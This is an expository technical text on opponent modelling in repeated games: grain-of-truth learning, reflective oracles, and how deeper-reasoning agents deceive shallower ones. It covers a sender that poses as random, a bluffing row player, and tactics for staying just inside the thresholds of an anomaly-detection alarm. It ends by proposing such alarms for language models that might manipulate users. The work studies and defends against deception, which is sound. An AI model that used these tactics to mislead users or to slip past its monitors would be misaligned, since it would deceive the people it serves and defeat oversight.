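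A level-1 agent loses to a level-2 opponent in matching pennies because its designer left that opponent out of its model set. The opponent is a short program that always finishes, and a level-3 agent can model it completely. Strategy levels prevent self-reference, much as Russell avoided his paradox by allowing sets to contain only sets of a lower type, so the impossibility results are not needed to explain this loss. They matter when the designer tries to fix the problem, because they show that no enlargement of the model set will produce an agent that is optimal against everyone.

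A shallow agent can sometimes predict a deeper agent's actions with a subintentional model, without inferring its intentions. For example, a level-3 player who always plays rock is easy to beat without knowing why it does so. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) write in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* that shallower agents are formally incapable of accurate inferences about the intentions of deeper ones. This is true of intentions represented within the hierarchy, but it doesn't rule out predicting actions. An agent that can't be optimal against every opponent may also still be able to guarantee a decent score, as the coin does.

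### When beliefs contain a grain of truth

Learning works much better if the agent hasn't ruled out its opponent's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who repeat the same game forever and see each other's actions. Each player knows its own payoffs, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. The main condition is that each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning they give positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer prove that the players will eventually predict each other's play accurately and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

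The prediction half of the theorem follows from a simple property of Bayes' rule. If the true strategy has a prior probability of $w$, a player's overall forecast gives every sequence of moves at least $w$ times its true probability. This limits the player's total forecasting error over the entire game:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{KL}(\text{true}_t \,\|\, \text{forecast}_t)\Big] \le \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

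KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the true probabilities. Suppose $w$ is 1% and the opponent plays heads 90% of the time. Then the player will forecast heads at 60% or less in at most about 20 rounds on average, however long the game lasts.

The level-1 matcher has no such protection. It gives every finite series of moves a positive probability, but it gives endless alternation zero probability, since every two rounds multiply that probability by 0.21. A grain of truth is sufficient but not necessary. For example, someone who estimates a coin's bias from a uniform prior gives zero probability to its exact value and still learns to predict the coin's tosses.

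Accurate prediction also promises less than it might seem to. It doesn't recover what the player lost while learning, and the equilibrium may be a bad one for both players. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do best together if both cooperate, but in each round either gains by defecting. Suppose both consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other defects, then defect forever", including one that never defects first. The best response to any belief about these strategies is another of them:

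- Once anyone has defected, a player expects the other to defect forever, so it does the same.
- Until then, it cooperates unless it thinks the other is likely to defect soon.

Each player's beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth, and the players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever, depending on their priors. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) is added to the set, the best response may fall outside it, and the players' beliefs may then no longer contain a grain of truth.

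Finite strategy levels make a mutual grain of truth very hard to achieve. If $j$ is below $i$'s level, $i$ can have a correct model of $j$, but $j$ has no model of $i$ as it really is. Both can then have a grain of truth only if one of $j$'s simpler models behaves exactly as $i$ does. For the theorem, a model only has to predict the right behaviour, so a finite-state controller that happens to act like $i$ would be enough.

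In 2006 Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz extended the convergence result to I-POMDPs, where agents see neither the state nor each other's actions. If the agents' initial beliefs are compatible with the truth in a similar sense, their behaviour converges to a *subjective equilibrium*, where each agent plays a best response to its beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what it will observe. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently. For example, an agent that never opens a door because it wrongly expects the other agent to retaliate will never discover its mistake.

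Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz then struggled to demonstrate this convergence on a computer, because few initial beliefs they could find were both natural and compatible with the truth. This made them doubt that equilibrium is a good guide for agents in such settings. A designer could write each agent's real strategy into the other's prior, but that would assume much of the agreement that learning was supposed to produce. Nachbar makes a similar objection.

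### Reflective oracles

A large set of strategies that satisfies the grain-of-truth condition must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Leike and colleagues built such a set without using levels. All the agents are randomized programs with access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about such programs. A program can query the oracle on whether program $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher than $p$ and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly $p$, the answer may be random. The answer may also be random in some cases where $T$ might never finish.

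Program $T$ may itself consult the oracle, and randomization prevents the usual paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle returns yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q < 1/2$, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always return yes, which would make $q = 1$. If $q > 1/2$, the same reasoning gives $q = 0$. The only consistent value is $q = 1/2$, where the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half and the oracle is therefore allowed to randomize.

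Matching pennies works the same way. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to play heads. The matcher then plays the opponent's likelier side, and the opponent plays the opposite of the matcher's likelier side. If the opponent were more likely to play heads, the matcher would certainly play heads, so the opponent would certainly play tails, which is a contradiction. The same happens if the opponent is more likely to play tails. So both must play each side half the time, which is the equilibrium. Neither player models the other as less sophisticated than itself.

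An agent with the oracle can also find a best response. It calculates what two actions are worth and asks the oracle which is better. If they are equal, either answer works. The best response is therefore a program with access to the oracle, like the strategies it responds to. The set of such strategies contains both every strategy that an ordinary program can play and the best responses that the theorem needs.

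Leike and colleagues used this set to study agents that know neither their opponents nor the rules of the game. Ordinary Bayesian agents can fail here even with a grain of truth. An agent whose prior suggests that a harmless action could do permanent damage will avoid the action and never discover the mistake. Leike and colleagues therefore studied agents that use *Thompson sampling*. These agents pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. This makes them explore enough for their strategies to approach best responses to each other in any game that a program can simulate.

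The 2016 paper didn't fully prove the result for the setting Kalai and Lehrer studied, in which ordinary Bayesian players play a known repeated game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They give each player a prior that covers all the strategies in the set and show that the players converge to an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time.

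Wyeth and colleagues also explain why the earlier impossibility results don't apply. Nachbar's theorem requires the set of strategies to contain a deterministic version of every randomizing strategy, and theirs doesn't. For example, one strategy uses a numbered list of all programs. In round $t$, it asks the oracle what program $t$ would do next and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so each one differs from this strategy in at least one round.

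A 2001 theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young raises a different difficulty. If the payoffs in matching pennies change by small random amounts, heads and tails are almost never exactly equal in value. Rational players then have no reason to randomize, and they almost never learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set doesn't allow such arbitrary changes. The oracle also decides how to complete the forecasts of programs that never finish, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

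No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are *limit computable*. This means a program can produce guesses that get as close as you like to the oracle's answers, although it can never determine how close they are. Similarly, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the optimal actions of an agent with infinitely nested beliefs only asymptotically computable.

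All the agents must also use the same oracle, which is the harder requirement. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each asks an oracle which side the other is more likely to take, then takes the same side. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are equally consistent, so one reflective oracle may give the answer left and another right. The drivers pass safely if they share an oracle but may crash if they don't, even though each relied on an answer that would have been correct if the other had used the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say that this assumption is hard to justify, though they speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Harsanyi's common prior poses the same problem.

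## Facing an opponent who reasons more deeply

No real agent has a reflective oracle, so an agent with a finite strategy level will sometimes meet an opponent that predicts it better than it predicts the opponent. The level-2 player in matching pennies used this advantage only to predict the next move. In many longer games, a deeper player can also influence the shallower agent's beliefs, because the shallower agent bases them on the deeper player's actions.

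### Acting for the effect on beliefs

Suppose $j$ reasons more deeply than $i$ and has a correct model of it. An action by $j$ affects $j$'s reward on the same turn, and it also affects later rewards by changing what $i$ believes. Alon and colleagues write this later effect as a product of three terms:

$$\frac{\partial V_j^{t+1}}{\partial \pi_j^{t}} = \frac{\partial V_j^{t+1}}{\partial \pi_i^{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial \pi_i^{t+1}}{\partial b_i^{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial b_i^{t+1}}{\partial \pi_j^{t}}$$

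Here $V_j^{t+1}$ is the total reward that $j$ expects from the next turn onwards, $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the policies, and $b_i$ is $i$'s belief. From right to left, the terms describe how a change in $j$'s policy changes what $i$ believes, how the new belief changes what $i$ does, and how $i$'s new behaviour changes $j$'s reward. Agent $j$ doesn't need to be programmed to deceive, because an I-POMDP planner already simulates $i$'s belief updates when it compares its own actions, and will choose a misleading action whenever that gives the highest expected reward.

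### A sender who pretends to be random

Alon and colleagues demonstrate this with a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. They split the money that way if the receiver accepts, and neither gets anything if the receiver rejects.

The receiver is at level 1 (DoM(0) in the paper) and can represent only two kinds of sender. A random sender picks each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, whatever the receiver does. A threshold sender wants to keep at least 0.1 or at least 0.5, depending on its type. It usually starts with a low offer, raises it after each rejection until it reaches its threshold, and never goes above an offer that the receiver has accepted.

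Against a threshold sender, the receiver does best to reject the first few offers and wait for better ones. Rejecting a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept whatever it gets. A level-2 sender knows this and therefore pretends to be random.

The sender that reasons more deeply opens with a fairly high offer, such as 0.5. A random sender makes that offer 9% of the time, while under the paper's choice rule a threshold sender would do so only about 1% of the time. If the receiver initially considers the random sender and the two threshold senders equally likely, this offer raises the probability it assigns to the random sender from 33% to 80%. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them.

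A person who got ten offers in a row of 0.1 or less would stop believing that the sender was picking at random, since a random sender would do this only about once in 25 million series of ten. Bayes' rule only compares the receiver's hypotheses with each other, so it doesn't include this check, and a random sender is exactly as likely to produce ten offers of 0.1 as any other series of ten.

Alon and colleagues emphasise these equal likelihoods, which don't quite explain the result on their own. Threshold senders make low offers too, so a run of low offers should shift the receiver's belief back towards them. The sender can prevent this by breaking the threshold senders' rules once. If it offers 0.5, sees the receiver accept, and then offers 0.6, the probabilities of both threshold hypotheses drop to zero. The receiver then stays certain that the sender is random, whatever it offers later.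 None of the receiver's hypotheses describes the actual sender, which plans around the receiver's beliefs.

In the simulations, "random" remained the receiver's leading hypothesis throughout the game. The sender kept about 40% more than the receiver expected if its threshold was 0.1, and about 70% more if its threshold was 0.5.

The sender can pose as any type that the receiver would treat better than the sender's real type, not just as a random sender. This complicates the advice to give an agent a wide range of opponent models, because each new model gives the sender another type to pose as.

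### Measuring what the deception costs

Alon and colleagues measure the damage by *regret*. They compare what the deceived agent $i$ earns with what it would have earned against the same action if it had reasoned two levels more deeply, which is one level above the deceiver:

$$\text{Reg}_i^t = \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i}\big[u_i(a_i, a_j^t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i^{+2}}\big[u_i(a_i, a_j^t)\big]$$

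Here $\pi_i$ is the policy that $i$ follows because of its false belief, and $\pi_i^{+2}$ is the policy of the deeper version of $i$. A negative number means that the deception has cost $i$ something. Agent $i$ can't compute the second term, so it uses an estimate instead, the difference between its actual reward and the reward it expected:

$$\widehat{\text{Reg}}_i^t = r_i^t - \mathbb{E}[r_i^t]$$

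A receiver that is sure the sender is random expects 0.5 a round. If it gets 0.1, the estimate is −0.4.

The two quantities can differ widely. The level-1 matcher in matching pennies expected to win 0.08 points a round and lost 1, so its estimated regret was −1.08. A level-3 matcher would have won every round, so the true regret was −2. In the ultimatum game, the first formula misses the loss. A deeper receiver would reject an offer of 0.1 and earn nothing in that round, which makes accepting look better, but the rejection would bring higher offers later. The estimate can also be negative by chance, since a truly random sender sometimes offers 0.1. It is more useful as a warning than as a measure of the loss.

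### A bluff and a counter-bluff

The second example is a zero-sum game that also lasts 12 rounds. A coin toss selects one of two payoff tables, and only the row player knows which. Both players see each other's moves, but they don't learn their scores until the end. Each number in the tables is the amount the row player wins and the column player loses.

| Row player's move | Table 1: Left | Table 1: Middle | Table 1: Right | Table 2: Left | Table 2: Middle | Table 2: Right |
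|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A level-0 row player assumes that the column player moves at random. In table 1, Top then earns 2 on average and Bottom earns 0.67, so the row player plays Top. In table 2, it plays Bottom. A level-1 column player can work out from these moves which table is being played and choose the column that gives both players 0.

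A level-2 row player bluffs. If the real table is table 1, it plays Bottom. The column player then concludes that the real table is table 2 and picks Left, so the row player wins 4 points. The difference between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points, close to the maximum of 8.

A level-3 column player recognizes the bluff. When the row player plays Bottom in table 1, the column player picks Right and wins 2. The row player has no model of a column player that would do this on purpose, so it attributes the choice to random error and continues to bluff.

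### When both players want the same thing

If the two players share a goal, a deeper player has no reason to mislead its partner. It can choose an action to give its partner useful information, as the Sender does in the tacit communication game. But depth helps only if it fits the partner's depth. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) argues that agents coordinate best with partners exactly one level above or below them, and recommends that an agent adapt its depth to its partner.

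In the simulated crossing, only level-1 drivers give way, so two drivers at neighbouring levels get through without trouble. However, two level-1 drivers both wait, and a level-2 driver may hit a level-0 driver because neither gives way.

### Noticing a problem without understanding it

The deceived receiver cannot work out what the sender is doing, but it can notice that no sender it knows of would behave this way. Alon and colleagues add a test for this to the I-POMDP and call it the ℵ-mechanism (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). After every round, the agent goes through these steps:

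1. For each type of opponent in its model set, it simulates 200 opponents of that type responding to its own moves. This gives 200 series of actions and 200 reward totals.
2. It compresses each series with gzip, a standard file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive series more than varied ones. It then checks that the real opponent's series compresses about as well as the simulated ones. The result has to lie between the percentiles $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If a type's actions don't depend on earlier rounds, the agent can compare the frequencies of the actions instead.
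3. It checks that its own total reward lies between the percentiles $\omega$ and $1-\omega$ of the simulated totals.
4. It crosses off every type that fails either check. It never restores a type, because it assumes that opponents don't change type during a game.
5. If any type is left, it acts on its beliefs as usual. If none is left, it switches to a fallback policy that doesn't use the opponent model.

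In a zero-sum game, the agent falls back on the action with the best worst case (maximin). In the ultimatum game, it rejects every offer from then on, a rule game theorists call a *grim trigger*.

If the receiver rejects an offer of 0.1, it loses 0.1 and the sender loses 0.9. The sender can simulate the receiver, including its test, so it knows which offers will end the game. This depth of reasoning lets the sender deceive the receiver, but it also makes the threat work, because a sender that couldn't predict the punishment would have no reason to avoid it.

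The reward check limits how little a sender can offer while posing as random. A receiver that accepts 12 random offers gets 6 units on average. To pass, the sender has to give at least about 4.6 units over the whole game with $\omega = 0.1$, and about 5.4 with $\omega = 0.3$. Twelve offers of 0.1 would total 1.2, well below either threshold. Repeating the same offer every time would also fail the compression check.

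### How well the alarm works

In the simulations, level-2 senders still posed as random, but they varied their offers and paid more. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender usually dropped the disguise before the end. Once the only offers that would pass were too expensive, it made a lower offer and set off the alarm. With $\delta = 0.3$, the low-threshold sender did this after six rounds.

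A smaller gap between the players doesn't mean the receiver is better off. The next table gives the receiver's average reward per round. For the two deceptive senders, the comparison figure is 0.1, which Alon and colleagues call the "sucker payoff".

| Sender | Comparison figure | With the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, wants to keep at least 0.1 | 0.1 | Higher with most settings, about 0.2 with the best |
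| Level 2, wants to keep at least 0.5 | 0.1 | Lower, except with the most lenient settings |
| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 with lenient settings, almost nothing with strict ones |

Against the high-threshold sender, the alarm usually lowered both players' rewards. Against the low-threshold sender, the best settings gained the receiver 0.1 per round. Against a truly random sender, the alarm lost the receiver at least 0.1 per round. Even if one setting achieved both the best gain and the smallest loss, the alarm would raise the receiver's average reward only if more than half of the seemingly random senders were deceivers. The case for the alarm is stronger if its reputation deters deceivers.

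The results in the zero-sum game are better. Alon and colleagues gave the alarm to the level-2 row player, which had been losing 2 points a round to the level-3 column player. Since the scores stay hidden, only the check on actions can work. The column player chooses Right far more often than a level-1 player would, which sets off the alarm. The row player then stops bluffing and plays its maximin move, as a level-0 player would. That move is Top in table 1 and Bottom in table 2. The column player's best reply gives both players 0.

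### What other safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to use no opponent model. In a zero-sum game, a maximin or equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent, however deeply it reasons. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that the same strategy may take no advantage of an opponent who plays very badly. In matching pennies, an agent that tosses a coin gives up the 0.4 points a round it could win from an opponent who plays one side 70% of the time. In the game with two payoff tables, always picking Right limits the column player's loss to 2 points a round, whereas it could otherwise lose 4 to a bluff. But against an honest row player, always picking Right loses 2 points a round, while trusting the row player's moves would lose nothing.

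Researchers on *safe opponent exploitation* try to recover some of this. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define it as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. Nobody can compute an exact equilibrium in games as large as no-limit Texas hold 'em, so Jeary and Turrini lower the guarantee to what the player's approximate strategy would earn in the worst case.

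In matching pennies, an agent that must guarantee an expected score of at least zero cannot exploit its opponent, because any preference for heads or tails could make it lose on average. An agent that accepts a small, fixed risk can do much better. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes earlier work by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm that weighs exploitation against an explicit safety allowance. Suppose the level-1 matcher follows its opponent model until it is 10 points down, then tosses a coin for the rest of the match. No opponent can take more than 10 points from it on average, however deeply that opponent reasons. If the matcher has already identified a 70% habit and the opponent keeps to it, the chance that bad luck ever puts the matcher 10 points down is $(3/7)^{10}$, or about 1 in 4,800.

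*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) tests an algorithm that keeps almost all of the equilibrium guarantee and still wins steadily against weak opponents. Against an opponent close to equilibrium, the algorithm made money, while an unrestricted learning algorithm lost money. Against a very weak opponent, the unrestricted algorithm started winning sooner and eventually overtook it.

None of this helps much in the ultimatum game. The sender can always offer nothing, so the receiver cannot guarantee itself more than zero.

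Another option is to include a worst-case opponent among the hypotheses. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) develops a version in which the agent assumes that its opponent plays the most harmful strategy with some fixed probability and otherwise behaves as expected. It cites results in which this made a player much less exploitable while only slightly reducing its winnings against other opponents. This compromise isn't possible in matching pennies. If the agent expects its opponent to play one side 70% of the time, but gives the worst case a probability $p$, its best guess has an expected payoff of $0.4(1-p) - p$. This is positive when $p$ is below $2/7$, so the agent follows its model completely and has no protection against the worst case. Above $2/7$, it chooses at random with equal odds and gains nothing from the opponent's habit.

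The agent could instead update the probability of the worst case as it plays. Suppose the level-1 matcher starts with a 1% probability that its opponent foresees its likeliest move and plays the other side. This isn't an ordinary I-POMDP model, because the opponent's move depends on the matcher's own policy. Four losses like those in the earlier match would raise the 1% to 19%. Once the probability passes 14%, tossing a coin is better than acting on the 0.16-point advantage that the matcher thinks it has. Such a small prior lowers the matcher's score very little against a simple opponent. But the hypothesis has to allow for an occasional win, or a clever opponent could disprove it by losing one round on purpose.

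An agent can also learn a response from experience. If the opponent is learning too, a model fitted to its past play is always out of date. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) deals with this by simulating how the opponent would respond to the agent's current policy, then to the agent's reply, and so on, producing a set of opponent models at different levels. Alon and colleagues object that the method gives the agent no way to tell when the opponent's depth of reasoning exceeds its own, so the agent doesn't know when to retrain. An agent in a 12-round game also doesn't have time to train.

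Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, gave their pursuers a library of responses trained beforehand, one for each level of evader. The usual rule is to estimate the evader's level and use the matching response. A selector trained by reinforcement learning to choose whichever response earns the highest reward did better than this rule, and it often chose a response that didn't match the evader's true level.

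Responding to the opponent's most likely level doesn't always give the highest expected payoff. In rock-paper-scissors with Poisson weights, the level-2 player thinks its opponent is more likely to be level 1 than level 0, but expects to earn more by playing the best response to level 0. The pursuit experiments support learning from rewards instead of labels, but every evader came from the library, so they don't show how the selector would handle an evader that reasons more deeply than those in the library.

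Finally, the agent could reason more deeply itself. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulated this in the ultimatum game. A receiver one level above the deceptive sender detected the deception. But receivers that reasoned too deeply for their partner also mistook sincere behaviour for deception and lost money by reacting to it. The paper compares this to waving at a friend who doesn't wave back and concluding that they are ignoring you, when they just haven't seen you.

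### Planning around the alarm

An opponent that reasons more deeply and knows how the alarm works can stay just inside its limits. Alon and colleagues allow their senders to do this and admit that the senders learn a new form of deception as a result, but argue that the opponent still has less freedom than it would without the alarm. To gain anything, it must at some point deviate from the behaviour it is imitating, because the receiver is already playing its best response to that behaviour.

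This reply is convincing for the reward check, which directly limits how much the opponent can take, but weaker for the check on actions, since a sender can vary its offers and still keep them low. It also assumes the receiver would be content with what the imitated type pays. A sender that would have conceded more under pressure can imitate a stingier type perfectly and never set off the alarm. Alon and colleagues expect the method to work against opponents that reason even more deeply, but leave that test to future work.

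Another weakness is that the threat to reject all later offers loses force with each round. Alon and colleagues mention an opponent that is unusually generous until the end and then betrays the agent. The alarm also reacts to rewards that are too high, so it might catch this opponent early, but it would also make the agent punish an honestly generous one.

### False alarms

With $\delta$ and $\omega$ both at 0.1, the alarm went off against a truly random sender in slightly under half of the games. With strict settings, it went off in almost all of them. This design makes false alarms hard to avoid because the agent repeats the reward check every round and never restores a type that has failed. At $\omega = 0.3$, the check accepts only the middle 40% of the simulated totals, so a truly random sender fails it about 60% of the time in any given round. A limit on the total loss, like the matcher's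 10 points, causes far fewer false alarms in a long game, but 12 rounds provide too little evidence for any test to be both quick and reliable.

Alon and colleagues accept that no setting is best against every opponent. They suggest learning the settings from experience and replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well each type fits. They also propose adding all the lower levels to the model set, because the current version can mistake an opponent that is too simple for one that is too deep. A wrong guess about the opponent's rewards or an unusually erratic opponent can also set off the alarm, so permanent punishment is a severe response.

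The work that inspired the method used a milder response. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, modelled irritation in a trust game, where one player invests money with another, who decides how much to return. *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust* sets out the rule. The player moves a fixed step towards an "irritated" policy each time the partner pays less than expected, and one step back each time the partner pays more than expected. Under the irritated policy, the player doesn't plan ahead or consider the partner's beliefs. With a step of 0.25, it takes four disappointments to become fully irritated, so a single false alarm does little harm.

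This rule weakens the player's threat. A partner who can predict the player could alternate between paying far too little and slightly too much without ever moving the player more than one step towards irritation. To prevent this, the rule would need to account for the size of each shortfall, as a running total does.

Alon and colleagues suggest using a similar alarm on language models that might try to manipulate their users, by comparing a model's output with the output expected in that context. In the ultimatum game, the receiver knows exactly how a random sender behaves, but nobody has an equally precise description of how an honest language model would answer a given question. Missed deceptions and false alarms would therefore be harder to control.
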